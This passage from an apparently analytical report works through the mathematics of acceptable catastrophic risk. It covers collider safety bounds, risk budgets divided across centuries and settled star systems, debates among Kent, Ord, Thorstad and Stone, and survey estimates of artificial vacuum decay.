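With six billion people alive, a 2 × 10^-8 probability of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths. Kent argues that no government would have authorised the collider if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people. He also assumes that society should be at least as averse to a gamble as to a certain loss with the same expected value, and that the deaths of N people are at least N times as bad as one death. It follows that a risk of 2 × 10^-8 would be unacceptable too. The head of the safety panel at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But without some multiplication of this kind, a one in 50 million chance of killing one person would count the same as an equal chance of killing everyone.

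Dar and colleagues claimed that their bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. A risk of 2 × 10^-8 per decade over that period would give one expected catastrophe and a 63% chance of at least one. These figures don't show that the collider was dangerous. Kent stresses that they were upper bounds, and that the true risk was zero if current theory is right. He objected that the bounds alone could not justify the reassurance.

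Kent then proposed a ceiling on the risk. The UK's National Radiological Protection Board wanted the yearly risk of serious harm from a nuclear waste site to be below one in a million, which Kent took as a limit on events that would kill about five people. Scaled to an event that would kill six billion, the limit is about 10^-15 per year, and he argued that an acceptable risk should be far lower. He also counted future lives. If ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives a century, 10^17 people will live over a billion years, ten million times as many as are alive at once. This lowers the ceiling to 10^-22 per year, or 10^-13 over the whole billion years.

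The first step is open to question because the board's limit applied to the people most at risk from a site, and a limit on individual risk does not become stricter when more people share the danger. Deriving 10^-15 from the radiation rules requires the extra premise that a catastrophe is worse in proportion to the number of people it kills. That premise is reasonable, and Kent argues for it separately, but his ceiling depends on it at least as much as on the radiation policy.

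Kent's ceiling, like k/V, is inversely proportional to the loss, but it does not account for costs or benefits. He partly accepts this objection, since physics experiments might lead to discoveries that save many future lives. He is less persuaded by the "asteroid test", which allows an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid (roughly one in a billion per year). An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

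### As far as reasonably practicable

Under the British rule, an operator must take a further precaution unless its cost would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. Regulators can combine this rule with numerical thresholds. For waste sites, the radiation board set a maximum risk of one in 100,000 per year and wanted operators to keep reducing the risk until it was below one in a million.

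In the earlier formula, an ordinary buyer stops reducing p when the next small reduction costs as much as it saves. Someone who follows the British rule continues until it costs, say, ten times as much as it saves. The best p then becomes k/(10V), or 10^-11 in the example, and the total cost rises by only 6%. Van Dantzig similarly wrote that people would spend a multiple of the damage from a flood to prevent it.

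This makes the rule attractive when V is uncertain and extra safety is cheap. Its weakness is that what counts as practicable depends on the money and technology available at the time. A poor or hurried generation could do everything practicable and still leave a one in a thousand chance of total failure per century. Because the rule sets no limit on total risk, every generation could satisfy it at that level, and the chance of surviving a billion years would be about e^-10,000.

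How much risk to accept depends on what has to be protected, as a discussion of Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* illustrates. One of the essay's authors had estimated that keeping data intact for a billion years might take 25 times the normal storage, a calculation this report examines later. A reader replied that a civilisation would then use 96% of its storage for redundancy, and asked whether this would weaken it against rivals. The reader also asked whether a civilisation without rivals might accept some risk of its values drifting in return for perhaps ten times as much usable storage.

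The author replied that the burden would be heavy if every bit needed such protection, but light if only a few crucial files did, such as the minds of a few decision-makers. If these files filled a millionth of the storage, 24 extra copies of them would take up 0.0024% of the original capacity. The author also thought that random errors might split a civilisation into factions, so even a civilisation indifferent to drift would want to prevent such errors. A civilisation whose values could be fully satisfied would have plenty of wealth left for safety, and one that always wanted more would still have reason to protect the far larger resources to come. Only a civilisation that cared less about the future, or did not much mind the most likely kinds of drift, might decide against the protection.

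The reply is convincing as long as somebody can identify the crucial files in advance and the machinery that reads them is equally well protected. If most of the data mattered, k would be a noticeable fraction of V. If each e-fold cut in the failure probability meant giving up 1% of everything the civilisation valued, the best failure probability would be 1%, and the reader would be right that accepting some drift makes sense.

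### Spending the share of later generations

Many generations share a risk budget for a billion years, and the earliest could use up most of it. Suppose the budget is 1% and every century gets an equal share, which is one in a billion. A single test at Compton's reported limit of three in a million would use the shares of 3,000 centuries, but only 0.03% of the whole budget. The test can therefore look reckless or trivial, depending on whether one compares its risk with a century's share or with the whole budget. If every century accepted one risk of that size, the expected number of catastrophes would be 30.

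There is a serious case for letting an early generation take more than an equal share of the risk budget. It may face dangers that cannot wait, and if it doesn't survive them, nobody will be left to use the rest of it. Later generations will probably be richer and know more, so they may be able to buy safety more cheaply. But for Dutch dikes, Eijgenraam's best guess is that technical progress will not offset the rising cost of making them higher.

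The case against an exception starts from the principle that people count equally whenever they are born. Kent sees no good reason to prefer an unknown contemporary to an unknown successor, and the radiation board's guidelines gave future people at least the same protection as people alive now. Later generations cannot consent to the risk or be compensated for it, and they may not lower their own risks enough to keep the total within budget. The generation that wants an exception also decides whether its own emergency justifies one. Kent objected to a milder form of this conflict of interest at Brookhaven, where the laboratory chose the scientists who would judge whether its experiment was safe.

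Discounting can settle the question in favour of the present without anyone deciding to do so. At the 1.5% net rate used for the dikes, a loss in a thousand years counts about one three-millionth as much as the same loss today. Even modest changes in the rate matter. Eijgenraam estimates that raising it from 4% to 7% would relax an optimal flood probability from one in 3,500 to one in 2,000 per year. Van Dantzig found it hard to see why the safety of posterity should depend so heavily on the interest rate at an arbitrary moment, but he used an interest rate because he had nothing better.

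Equal shares are harder to defend if a total failure would prevent later people from existing, because no one would be there to be deprived of a share. Kent concedes that it is hard to say who is harmed when lives never begin. On his figures, someone who gives those lives no weight would accept a risk limit ten million times higher.

Accepting extra risk early is easiest to justify when it makes later centuries safer. If a total risk of 1% is spread evenly over a billion years, an extra early risk of three in a million is justified if it reduces all later risk by more than 0.03% of its original level. This treats a failure as equally bad whenever it happens. If every lost century counts equally, an early failure is about twice as bad as the average later one, so the reduction must be at least 0.06%.

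## Dividing the accepted risk over time

The simplest way to turn a risk budget into a yearly limit is to give every year the same share. For a budget of 1% over a billion years, that is the rate of about 10^-11 per year calculated earlier, or one in a billion per century. This treats every generation alike, but it requires knowing the length of the horizon in advance. Suppose a civilisation keeps to 10^-11 per year for a billion years and then finds that it could last another hundred billion. It has already used up its budget, and if it continues at the same rate, the cumulative failure probability will reach about 64%.

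With no end date, any constant hazard rate above zero eventually pushes the cumulative probability of failure past any budget below 100%. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, start from this problem and look for ways to avoid it. Over an open-ended future, the hazard rate has to fall fast enough to keep the cumulative probability within the budget.

### Schedules with a finite total

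Suppose the risk in the first century is r and halves every century after that. The total is

r + r/2 + r/4 + r/8 + ... = 2r

so all of the future together adds only as much risk as the first century did. More generally, if each period's risk is a fraction q of the one before, the total is r/(1 − q). (These sums are expected numbers of failures.) The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) quotes a calculation of this kind by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year and people cut it each year to 80% of the previous year's level, the total for all time is 0.01/(1 − 0.8), or 5%.

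The 5% total depends on the yearly risk dropping very steeply. About half of the total risk comes in the first three years, and after a century the yearly chance of nuclear war would have to be about two in a trillion.

Steady effort is also not enough if its effect fades. *The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) found that cutting the yearly risk by the same percentage every year keeps the eventual probability of war below one, whatever the starting probability. If the percentage cut shrinks at a constant rate, the eventual probability goes to one. Suppose people cut a 1% yearly risk by 20%, then 10%, then 5%, and so on. The risk falls every year but levels off at about 0.65%, and at that rate war becomes nearly certain within a thousand years.

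Reducing the risk by a constant factor each century is sufficient to keep the total bounded, but not necessary. Some slower declines, however, are too slow. Suppose the risk in century n is r/n, so the tenth century has a tenth of the first century's risk. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... has no upper limit, because each doubling of the number of centuries adds at least another half. The total risk therefore eventually exceeds any fixed budget, although after ten million centuries it is still only 16.7 times the first century's risk.

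If the risk falls as r/n^α, with any fixed α greater than one, the total is finite. It is 1.64r when α is 2 and about 10.6r when α is 1.1. The table applies several schedules to a 1% budget over a billion years.

| Risk in century n | Limit for the first century | Limit for the 10,000th century | Expected failures if the horizon never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10^-9 | 10^-9 | No upper limit |
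| Falls as 1/√n | 1.6 × 10^-6 | 1.6 × 10^-8 | No upper limit |
| Falls as 1/n | 6 × 10^-4 | 6 × 10^-8 | No upper limit |
| Falls as 1/n² | 6 × 10^-3 | 6 × 10^-11 | 0.01 |
| Halves every century | 5 × 10^-3 | 5 × 10^-3013 | 0.01 |

The 1/n schedule has an infinite total, but the total grows slowly enough for the schedule to be practical. If the horizon turned out to be 10^14 years instead of a billion, the total would rise from 1% to only 1.7%, while a constant rate would give a thousand expected failures. Halving the risk every century gives a finite total, but after a million years the permitted probability is too small to have any conceivable physical meaning. A schedule that falls a little faster than 1/n has a finite total without requiring such small probabilities.

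Eubanks (2008) distinguishes two general ways to last for ever: being many, which natural selection relies on, and being smart, which a single civilisation has to rely on. Sandberg and Armstrong show that the first way needs little growth under ideal conditions. If each copy of something has a chance μ of being lost in a given period, losses are independent, and survivors quickly replace whatever is lost, the chance of losing all N copies in the same period is μ^N. N then has to grow only with the logarithm of time to keep the total risk finite.

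If μ is one in ten per century, for example, adding a copy each time the elapsed time grows fivefold makes the risk fall as about 1/t^1.43 and takes about ten extra copies over a billion years. Adding a copy only when the elapsed time grows tenfold makes the risk fall as 1/t, which is just too slow for an endless future. Sandberg and Armstrong expect that common-cause failures will eventually dominate in practice, and extra copies do not reduce those.

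### Existential security

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the goal of such a schedule *existential security*, meaning that existential risk is low and stays low. He defines existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, which includes an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia as well as extinction. He describes the total risk over the whole future as a strict budget, a non-renewable resource that generations have to share.

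In Ord's example, existential risk starts at 1% per century. If it stayed there, humanity could expect to last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already existed. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90.5%.

He gives two reasons why risk might keep falling without requiring ever more effort. Some actions, such as founding lasting institutions or learning how catastrophes happen, reduce the risk in many centuries at once. There may also be only a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover, so new centuries would eventually stop bringing new dangers. A constant risk can also be low enough if something outside human control ends the horizon. For example, a rate of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to 1% over a trillion years.

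The total risk can't be lower than the risk in the first century, however quickly risk falls afterwards. Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If that were the risk for the first century and it halved every century afterwards, humanity would have about a 70% chance of lasting indefinitely. Even if all later risk were eliminated, the total would still be one in six, more than sixteen times a 1% budget. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate can therefore apply a 1% budget only to the time after the present danger, and should say so, since the total risk counted from today would still be about 17.5%.

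### Thorstad's doubts and the replies to them

Thorstad argues that writers on existential risk often discuss cumulative risk when they should discuss risk per century. His main example is Bostrom's reduction of one-millionth of a percentage point, described earlier. Achieving it would require a risk per century about 100,000 times lower than many of these writers think it is now. He also objects that people alive today have little control over cumulative risk. They may be able to make this century and perhaps the next few safer, but probably not the millionth century from now.

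A second example shows how much the choice can matter. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its existing level. They assumed ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth at any time for a million years. In their most favourable case, with a 2% chance of such a catastrophe per century, saving one year of life cost about 12.5 cents. Thorstad added an extinction risk of 20% per century from all causes, which makes the million-year future very unlikely, and the cost rose to $50. When he also assumed the money would reduce biological risk only in the present century, the cost rose to $250.

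Adding the other risks multiplies the cost by 400, while switching to a single century multiplies it by only another five. So the example mainly shows why a schedule has to cover all hazards together, because eliminating one does little for survival over a million years if the rest stay at nearly 20% per century.

Keeping to a schedule also requires generations to coordinate, which is difficult. Suppose the target is an average risk of one in a million per century, and the present century runs a risk of one in ten. As Thorstad points out, at least 100,000 later generations would have to bring their risk to zero to make up for it. Each generation bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and none can punish later ones. He also asks how far it would be ethical to bind people who had no say in the agreement.

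Such a schedule is feasible only if risk can fall far enough. Many writers who think the present is very dangerous also think the danger is temporary, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. He shows that the value of reducing risk now depends heavily on how long the danger lasts and how far risk then falls. If risk stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries, and cutting this century's risk to 18% adds a tenth of a century. If the danger lasts two centuries and risk then drops to 0.01% per century, the same cut adds about 160 centuries. It adds only 1.6 centuries if risk drops to 1% instead, and only three if risk drops to 0.01% but the danger lasts twenty centuries.

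Thorstad doubts that the usual reasons for expecting such a drop are good enough. One is that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting more as a single community. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. Acting for all of humanity would multiply the number of people each of them has reason to protect by at most twenty, whereas risk would have to fall by a factor of thousands or more.

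He thinks the best argument comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, they spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Under certain conditions, risk rises and then falls exponentially towards zero. In the model, however, danger comes from consumption, whereas the writers who are most worried expect it to come from new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it. Finally, the model assumes that people spend the best possible amount on safety, but each country would rather let others pay.

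Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes at only one in 10,000 per century. Thorstad sees little reason to think that a few colonists on Mars would survive a pathogen or a hostile AI system that had killed everyone on Earth. Settlements many light years apart might have time to prepare, but they will not exist for millennia. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting one capable authority in charge of managing risks.

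These are good reasons to want a mechanism before believing in a steep fall, but they don't show that risk will stay high. In an online discussion of Thorstad's argument, one reader divided the future into two stages instead. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion years. Its overall chance is then one in a million. Raising that by Bostrom's one in 10^8 means raising the chance of surviving the first stage from 1% to 1.01%, which doesn't require anyone to control the distant future. Thorstad replied that a constant rate is a reasonable average only when risk varies little between centuries, and that people who assign a probability to a safe future still need to argue for it.

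The blog post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) makes a similar reply based on uncertainty. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a state of almost no risk is possible, perhaps with the help of very advanced AI. Suppose also that humanity, having avoided one catastrophe, has only a 10% chance of avoiding all the others until it reaches that state. The chance of a very long future is then 1%, which makes preventing the first catastrophe a hundred times less valuable than if survival were guaranteed. With enough at stake, preventing it could still be worth a great deal.

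One commenter objected that the argument now also has to assume that some powerful technology will remove nearly all other risks, which many people do not believe. Another thought safety was more likely to come from spreading across many star systems, which the next section examines. Even if Bentham's Bulldog is right, a 1% chance of a long future still leaves a 99% chance of losing it. His reply supports working to reduce risk, but a risk budget of 1% would require near certainty that the safe state is both possible and within reach.

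### Whether any risk above zero makes catastrophe certain

In 1960 the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty", and campaigners repeated the phrase in the 1980s. The reasoning resembles tossing a coin, where the chance of at least one head rises to 99.9% after ten tosses. The Strategist gives the example of a 1% chance of war every 40 years growing to 99% after 8,000 years. (With a constant chance, 200 such periods give about 87%, and 99% takes about 18,000 years.)

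The essay correctly points out that human decisions, unlike coin tosses, are not independent. For example, the risk of nuclear war was lower in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it higher in 1962. But the argument doesn't require independence. If the hazard rate never falls below some positive minimum ε per year, whatever happened before, the chance of surviving T years is at most (1 − ε)^T, which goes to zero as T grows. A crisis improves the long-run odds only if its lessons keep lowering the risk and people don't forget them.

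A minimum hazard rate makes catastrophe certain if the future has no end, but it may hardly matter over a finite horizon. At Kent's ceiling of 10^-22 per year, the chance of failure reaches 50% only after about 7 × 10^21 years, roughly 70 million times the longest estimate for the era of star formation.

The claim also assumes that somebody knows the rate. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that the hazard rate is 10^-12 per year and gives the other 10% to a rate of 10^-6 per year. The rate stays constant in either case. The probability of surviving a billion years is

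0.9 × exp(−0.001) + 0.1 × exp(−1,000) = 0.899

or about 90%. Averaging the two rates first gives about 10^-7 per year, and the survival formula then gives exp(−100), or about 4 × 10^-44. The two answers differ by more than 43 orders of magnitude, and the first is correct.

The average rate is accurate only for the first years. In the dangerous case, humanity would almost certainly fail within a few million years, so each further million years of survival is evidence for the safe case. The analyst should therefore lower the estimated rate as humanity survives longer.

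| Years survived | Probability of surviving this long | Confidence in the high rate | Estimated hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 10^-7 |
| 1 million | 93.7% | 3.9% | 4 × 10^-8 |
| 10 million | 90.0% | 0.0005% | 6 × 10^-12 |
| 1 billion | 89.9% | Practically zero | 10^-12 |

Only the estimate of the risk falls in this example, because the dangerous case would have become apparent by now. If the dangerous case is true anyway, the risk is as high as ever.

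The analyst can also spread uncertainty over many possible rates instead of two. Suppose the analyst's confidence falls off exponentially as the rate increases, with a mean rate m. The chance of surviving for time T is then 1/(1 + mT). With m at 10^-7 per year and T at a billion years, that is about 1%, again far better than the exp(−100) for a rate known to be m. After t years of survival, the estimated hazard rate is m/(1 + mt), which eventually falls as 1/t. The chance of survival still goes to zero in an endless future, but very slowly, as with the 1/n schedule above. It stays above zero only if the analyst has some confidence that the true rate is exactly zero or falls fast enough.

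### Flaws that are either present or absent

In the two-rate example, nearly all of the risk comes from the 10% chance that the dangerous case is true. Lowering the safe rate from 10^-12 to 10^-22 per year would reduce the cumulative failure probability only from 10.1% to 10.0%. To meet a 1% budget with the safe rate unchanged, the analyst would have to be more than 99% confident that the dangerous case is false. A later section discusses how tests and past experience can justify that much confidence.

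A design flaw behaves the same way. Suppose an archive has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that will eventually destroy it. This adds at most one percentage point to the cumulative failure probability, whether the archive has to last ten thousand years or ten billion. An independent 1% chance of destruction every century would leave it only a 37% chance of surviving ten thousand years. A stated "1% risk" is therefore of little use for a long horizon unless it is clear whether the risk occurs once or recurs every period.

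A risk budget can have separate allowances for existing flaws and recurring hazards. If the total is 1%, the designers might set aside 0.5% for existing flaws and divide the other 0.5% over a billion years, which leaves 5 × 10^-12 per year for recurring hazards. Dividing the allowance for flaws by a billion years as well would give a yearly figure that looks extremely strict but isn't the probability of anything that happens each year.

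The separation works only while the design stays the same. If engineers replace the design every thousand years, they will make a million new designs in a billion years, and each could introduce a fatal flaw. For these flaws together to add no more than 1% to the risk, the chance that a new design contains one must average at most one in 10^8. But a replacement can also remove an old flaw before anything triggers it, so keeping the first design forever is not automatically safer.

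## When many places can each cause the same catastrophe

The limits in the previous section apply to a whole civilisation, so if it has many sites, they have to share those limits. Extra sites provide redundancy, but if people at any one site could cause a total failure, each extra site also adds a place where such a failure can start.

### The safest number of sites

Suppose a civilisation has n sites, each with an independent chance p of local failure per period. Survivors rebuild lost sites, as in Sandberg and Armstrong's model of backup copies, so the chance of losing all the sites to local failures in one period is p^n.

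Suppose each site also has a chance r per period of triggering a total failure, for example through an experiment that destroys every site. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − r)^n, which is about nr when nr is small. The chance of losing everything in one period is then about

p^n + nr

Each new site multiplies p^n by p and adds r to nr. The table uses p = 0.01 and r = 10^-9.

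| Sites | All lost to local failures | One triggers a total failure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-2 | 10^-9 | 10^-2 |
| 3 | 10^-6 | 3 × 10^-9 | 1.0 × 10^-6 |
| 4 | 10^-8 | 4 × 10^-9 | 1.4 × 10^-8 |
| 5 | 10^-10 | 5 × 10^-9 | 5.1 × 10^-9 |
| 6 | 10^-12 | 6 × 10^-9 | 6.0 × 10^-9 |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 10^-6 | 10^-6 |
| 10 million | Practically zero | 10^-2 | 10^-2 |

Total risk is lowest with five sites. The fifth site removes 9.9 × 10^-9 of local risk and adds 10^-9 of shared risk. A sixth would remove only a tenth as much risk as it adds. With ten million sites, the civilisation faces as much risk as it did with one.

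The safest number of sites grows very slowly as r falls. Even if r were 10^-22, it would be only eleven, so a civilisation that settles millions of systems must have some reason other than safety. Near the minimum, r matters much more than p. Reducing p, each site's chance of local failure, by a factor of ten lowers the smallest possible sum from 5.1 × 10^-9 to 4.0 × 10^-9, while the same reduction in r, each site's chance of triggering a total failure, lowers it to 6 × 10^-10.

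Toby Ord described a model of this kind in a comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), an essay by Jordan Stone, a researcher at Imperial College London. In Ord's example, each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying civilisation everywhere. The total risk falls from about 10% per century with one planet to about seven in a million with six, then rises to 63% with a million planets. Ord calls the model overly simple and his numbers arbitrary, but it shows how easily risk can fall at first and then rise as settlement continues.

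### The limit for a settled galaxy

Suppose people settle 10^11 star systems and accept a 1% chance of total failure over a billion years. The exposure is 10^11 × 10^9 = 10^20 system-years, so with equal shares each system may run a risk of

0.01 ÷ 10^20 = 10^-22 per year

Over the era of star formation, which may last 10^12 to 10^14 years, the same budget allows only 10^-25 to 10^-27.

Kent's ceiling for physics experiments was also 10^-22 per year, but this is a coincidence. His figure was a limit for humanity as a whole. If an entire galaxy had to meet it, each of its systems could run a risk of only 10^-33 per year.

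Ord comments that, for dangers nobody can defend against, a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of risk every century. He thinks it might not be very hard for humanity to reduce its risk to 1% per century within a few centuries. Keeping the risk for a whole settled galaxy at 1% per century would require each system to reach 10^-13 per century, and he is less sure that this is possible. Even that would be far too dangerous, because 1% per century adds up to 100,000 expected failures over a billion years. The limit of 10^-22 per year is ten million times stricter than Ord's figure, which is equivalent to 10^-15 per year.

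Ord also considers applying a falling schedule to systems, giving each additional system a smaller share of the risk than the one before. But if each share were half the previous one, the hundredth system's limit would be about 6 × 10^29 times stricter than the first's, and settlers might add billions of systems within a few centuries. Equal shares seem more practical, though they require some idea of how many systems there will eventually be.

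Settling more systems may also gain less than it seems to. Suppose each of n systems triggers a total failure at a constant rate r per year, and suppose value depends on the number of system-years the civilisation gets. The civilisation lasts 1/(nr) years on average, so it can expect n × 1/(nr) = 1/r system-years, however many systems it has. Over a finite horizon T the expected number is

(1 − exp(−nrT)) ÷ r

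which rises with n but never exceeds 1/r. If r is 10^-12 per year and T is a billion years, a thousand systems can expect 6.3 × 10^11 system-years. A hundred billion systems can expect 10^12, only 58% more, and they would last ten years on average. This supports Ord's warning that, in the worst case, settling other systems might add no expected value at all.

All of this depends on what counts as a separate source of risk. Ord doubts that doubling a system's population would double its chance of causing a catastrophe, because a good government can restrain its most reckless citizens. Doubling the number of independently governed systems might double the risk, since any one of them could decide to neglect safety. So n should count independent governments with the means to destroy everything, which might exclude many settled systems.

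### Stone's case against interstellar settlement

Stone's essay argues that a large civilisation would almost certainly destroy itself. Some dangers could spread through a whole galaxy, such as self-copying machines that attack any civilisation they find, a hostile superintelligence, or the strange matter that people feared the Brookhaven collider might create. However small the chance that any one system starts such a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of hundreds of millions of independent systems does so approaches certainty over billions of years.

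Stone therefore wants a system of government in place before the first interstellar settlers leave. It would have to spread at least as fast as they do and be impossible to overthrow or evade. It would also have to know every way to cause a galaxy-wide catastrophe, observe anyone who tried one, and be able to stop them. Stone admits that this is close to a description of God. He later explained that "probably" in his title meant just over 50%.

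The arithmetic is right if the risk per system never falls below some minimum and the systems act independently. Most critics doubt that the dangers are real or unpreventable. Lukas Finnveden thinks people would find a solution if settlement would predictably end in disaster. Interstellar travel is slow and difficult, so he expects very capable AI systems to be developed first and have plenty of time to work on the problem, provided people manage to align them with human goals. Another commenter, Buck, suggests sending AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law.

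Finnveden also thinks defence probably has the advantage in space. An attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a tiny, very distant target, for example with a narrow laser beam, and the defender can move the target unpredictably while the beam is on its way. An advanced civilisation could also watch for self-replicating weapons and destroy them while they are still few. Stone expects attackers to win in the end because they can keep redesigning their weapons, but he concedes that this is a minority view among the people he has asked.

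The total risk implied by Stone's guesses depends heavily on this disagreement. He lists ten dangers, with a probability that each is possible and a probability that it would end a galactic civilisation. If they are independent, his figures imply a 99.6% chance that at least one is both possible and fatal to such a civilisation. The figure falls to 71% without self-replicating machines, superintelligence and aliens, where Finnveden favours the defence, and without social collapse, which Finnveden says would not spread from system to system. Stone also gives vacuum decay 50%, which Finnveden points out is roughly the chance that it is possible in principle. The chance that it is possible and that technology could cause it may be nearer 10%, which would lower the total to about 48%. Much of what remains comes from 10% guesses about very speculative physics, such as changes to the constants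 of nature.

Another commenter, Sharmake, thinks that a civilisation able to collect most of a star's energy would be nearly impossible to destroy unless current physics is badly wrong. He would have preferred a title about "unacknowledged tail risks". That title seems a fairer summary of the evidence, but a neglected risk of even a few per cent would exceed a risk budget of 1%.

A related dispute is about which catastrophes would spread between planets. In *The Precipice*, Ord writes that a hostile AI system or a collapse of the vacuum would probably affect every planet if it affected one. *Space settlement and the time of perils* accepts this for the vacuum but questions it for AI, diseases and computer viruses, which need someone at the destination to receive them. Some groups would settle new planets to get away from everyone else and might never make contact. Their isolation would protect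 them from an infection but also make them harder to monitor.

### Weaker, fewer or more similar actors

In a sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), Stone looks for ways to expand without this danger. The title uses a phrase from Bentham's Bulldog and echoes Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which describes a world where some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation by default. Stone now puts the chance that such galaxy-wide dangers are real at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day". He argues that they become inevitable only when the actors in space are powerful, numerous and likely to diverge, so preventing any one of these conditions would keep them from being inevitable.

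A civilisation could keep actors weak by capping the resources each may own below what a catastrophe requires. If only 1,000 of the 10^11 systems had the means to cause one, the limit for each of them would rise from 10^-22 to 10^-14 per year. However, an enforcer strong enough to maintain the cap could become corrupt or cause the catastrophe itself. If the systems policed one another instead, a few of them could still pool their resources. Stone also considers equipping every settlement with monitors that would only raise an alarm. If an unmonitored system had a one in a billion chance per year of causing a total failure, reaching 10^-22 would require any such monitoring to stop all but one in 10^13 attempts.

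To keep the number of actors low, people could stay at home and send out machines to harvest energy, or live in virtual worlds from which they cannot affect anything outside. These proposals, some of which come from Ord, reduce n without giving up most of the resources in space. They might not help if other civilisations exist, because one civilisation's restraint does not limit what the others do. Stone thinks the existence of aliens could even be a reason to expand quickly.

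The remaining option is to make the actors more alike. Suppose each of 10^11 systems has a one in a million chance of ever triggering a total failure. If they act independently, the expected number of triggers is 100,000. If they all run the same program and face the same conditions, either all of them trigger it or none does, and the chance of a total failure is one in a million.

But the same likeness removes the protection that extra sites give against local failures. If the five sites in the earlier example always failed together, the chance of losing them all would be 0.01 instead of 10^-10. Stone recognizes this conflict and gives the example of a virus in shared infrastructure that cripples every settlement. He expects the best arrangement to have enough independent colonies to survive local disasters, but few enough to monitor.

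Stone thinks that civilisations may also become alike without anyone planning it. If advanced civilisations tend to reach the same moral conclusions, few would risk destroying everything, and he considers this one of the best reasons to be less worried. But shared morals would mainly reduce deliberate acts and recklessness, and Ord's concern was that accidents increase with the number of systems even when all of them share the same goals.

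### Vacuum decay as a test case

Vacuum decay is the clearest example of a catastrophe that one site could cause for all, because nobody knows of any defence against it. The fields that fill space may be in a *false vacuum*, a state that is stable against small disturbances but has more energy than some other state. *Destroying the universe* (2026), a blog post, compares a false vacuum to an opened fizzy drink. The gas would be more stable outside the liquid, but small bubbles dissolve because forming their surface takes more energy than the gas releases. A bubble that passes a critical size keeps growing. In the same way, a large enough bubble of the lower-energy state would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path, with almost no warning.

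Vacuum decay could happen spontaneously, but probably not for an extremely long time. Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) reported that it might come 10,000 times sooner than physicists had thought, but still only after a very long wait. Settling more systems does not make spontaneous decay more likely, so settlement affects the risk only if technology can cause decay.

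For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues contacted 105 physicists about vacuum decay and received 20 replies. They first asked how likely it is that the present vacuum is only metastable, meaning that it could decay. The average answer was 45.6%. Seven people answered between 0 and 10%, six answered exactly 50%, often because they considered the matter unknowable, and seven answered between 70 and 95%. The disagreement was mostly about the Standard Model, the current theory of particle physics, which predicts a metastable vacuum only if it still holds at energies far beyond any experiment.

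The researchers then asked how likely it is, if the vacuum is metastable, that decay "could reliably be induced (purposefully or accidentally) with arbitrarily advanced technology". They report an average of 18.8%. Eleven people answered 0%, five answered 90% or more, one answered 10% and one 50%. With 20 people, those answers alone bring the average to at least 25.5%, so the reported figure is probably too low. Multiplying the reported averages for the two questions gives a chance of about 9% that someone could cause vacuum decay. Using 25.5% instead gives about 12%.

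Some of those who answered 0% argued that nature would already have caused the decay, in the hot early universe or at some point since. (A later section examines the evidence from cosmic rays.) Those who answered 90% or more thought that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow. Finnveden objects that the laws of physics allow some things that no civilisation could make, such as a black hole with a mass of 10^100 kilograms. The observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms.

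The survey is weak evidence for a probability, and Stone and colleagues do not claim that it represents physicists in general. Some people refused to take part because they feared that the press would use the results to attack current experiments. The researchers suspect that the same fear led some respondents to give lower answers. The word "reliably" is also a problem for a civilisation with many systems, because a method that worked once in a billion attempts would not be reliable, but if 10^11 systems each tried it once, about a hundred attempts would succeed.

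*Destroying the universe* estimates a chance of about 25% that an advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay by at least one of two routes. The first is through the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass and has a 70% chance of making the vacuum metastable. If it does, there is a 10% chance that a civilisation could trigger decay by arranging Higgs particles in exactly the right state, and a 6% chance that it could do so with tiny black holes (a 20% chance that they would trigger decay, times a 30% chance that a civilisation could make them if so). Together these give the Higgs route about a 10% chance. The second route is through unknown effects of quantum gravity, which have an 80% chance of making the vacuum metastable. With a 20% chance that someone could exploit this, the overall chance for this route is 16%.

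The obstacle in the Higgs case is precision. The required state contains less than a kilojoule of energy, but particle collisions would produce far too much debris along with it. Making the black holes with existing methods would take an accelerator nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way. This affects the multiplication by 10^11, because if only a galaxy-scale project could cause vacuum decay, each galaxy would count as one possible source and a single star system would contribute nothing.

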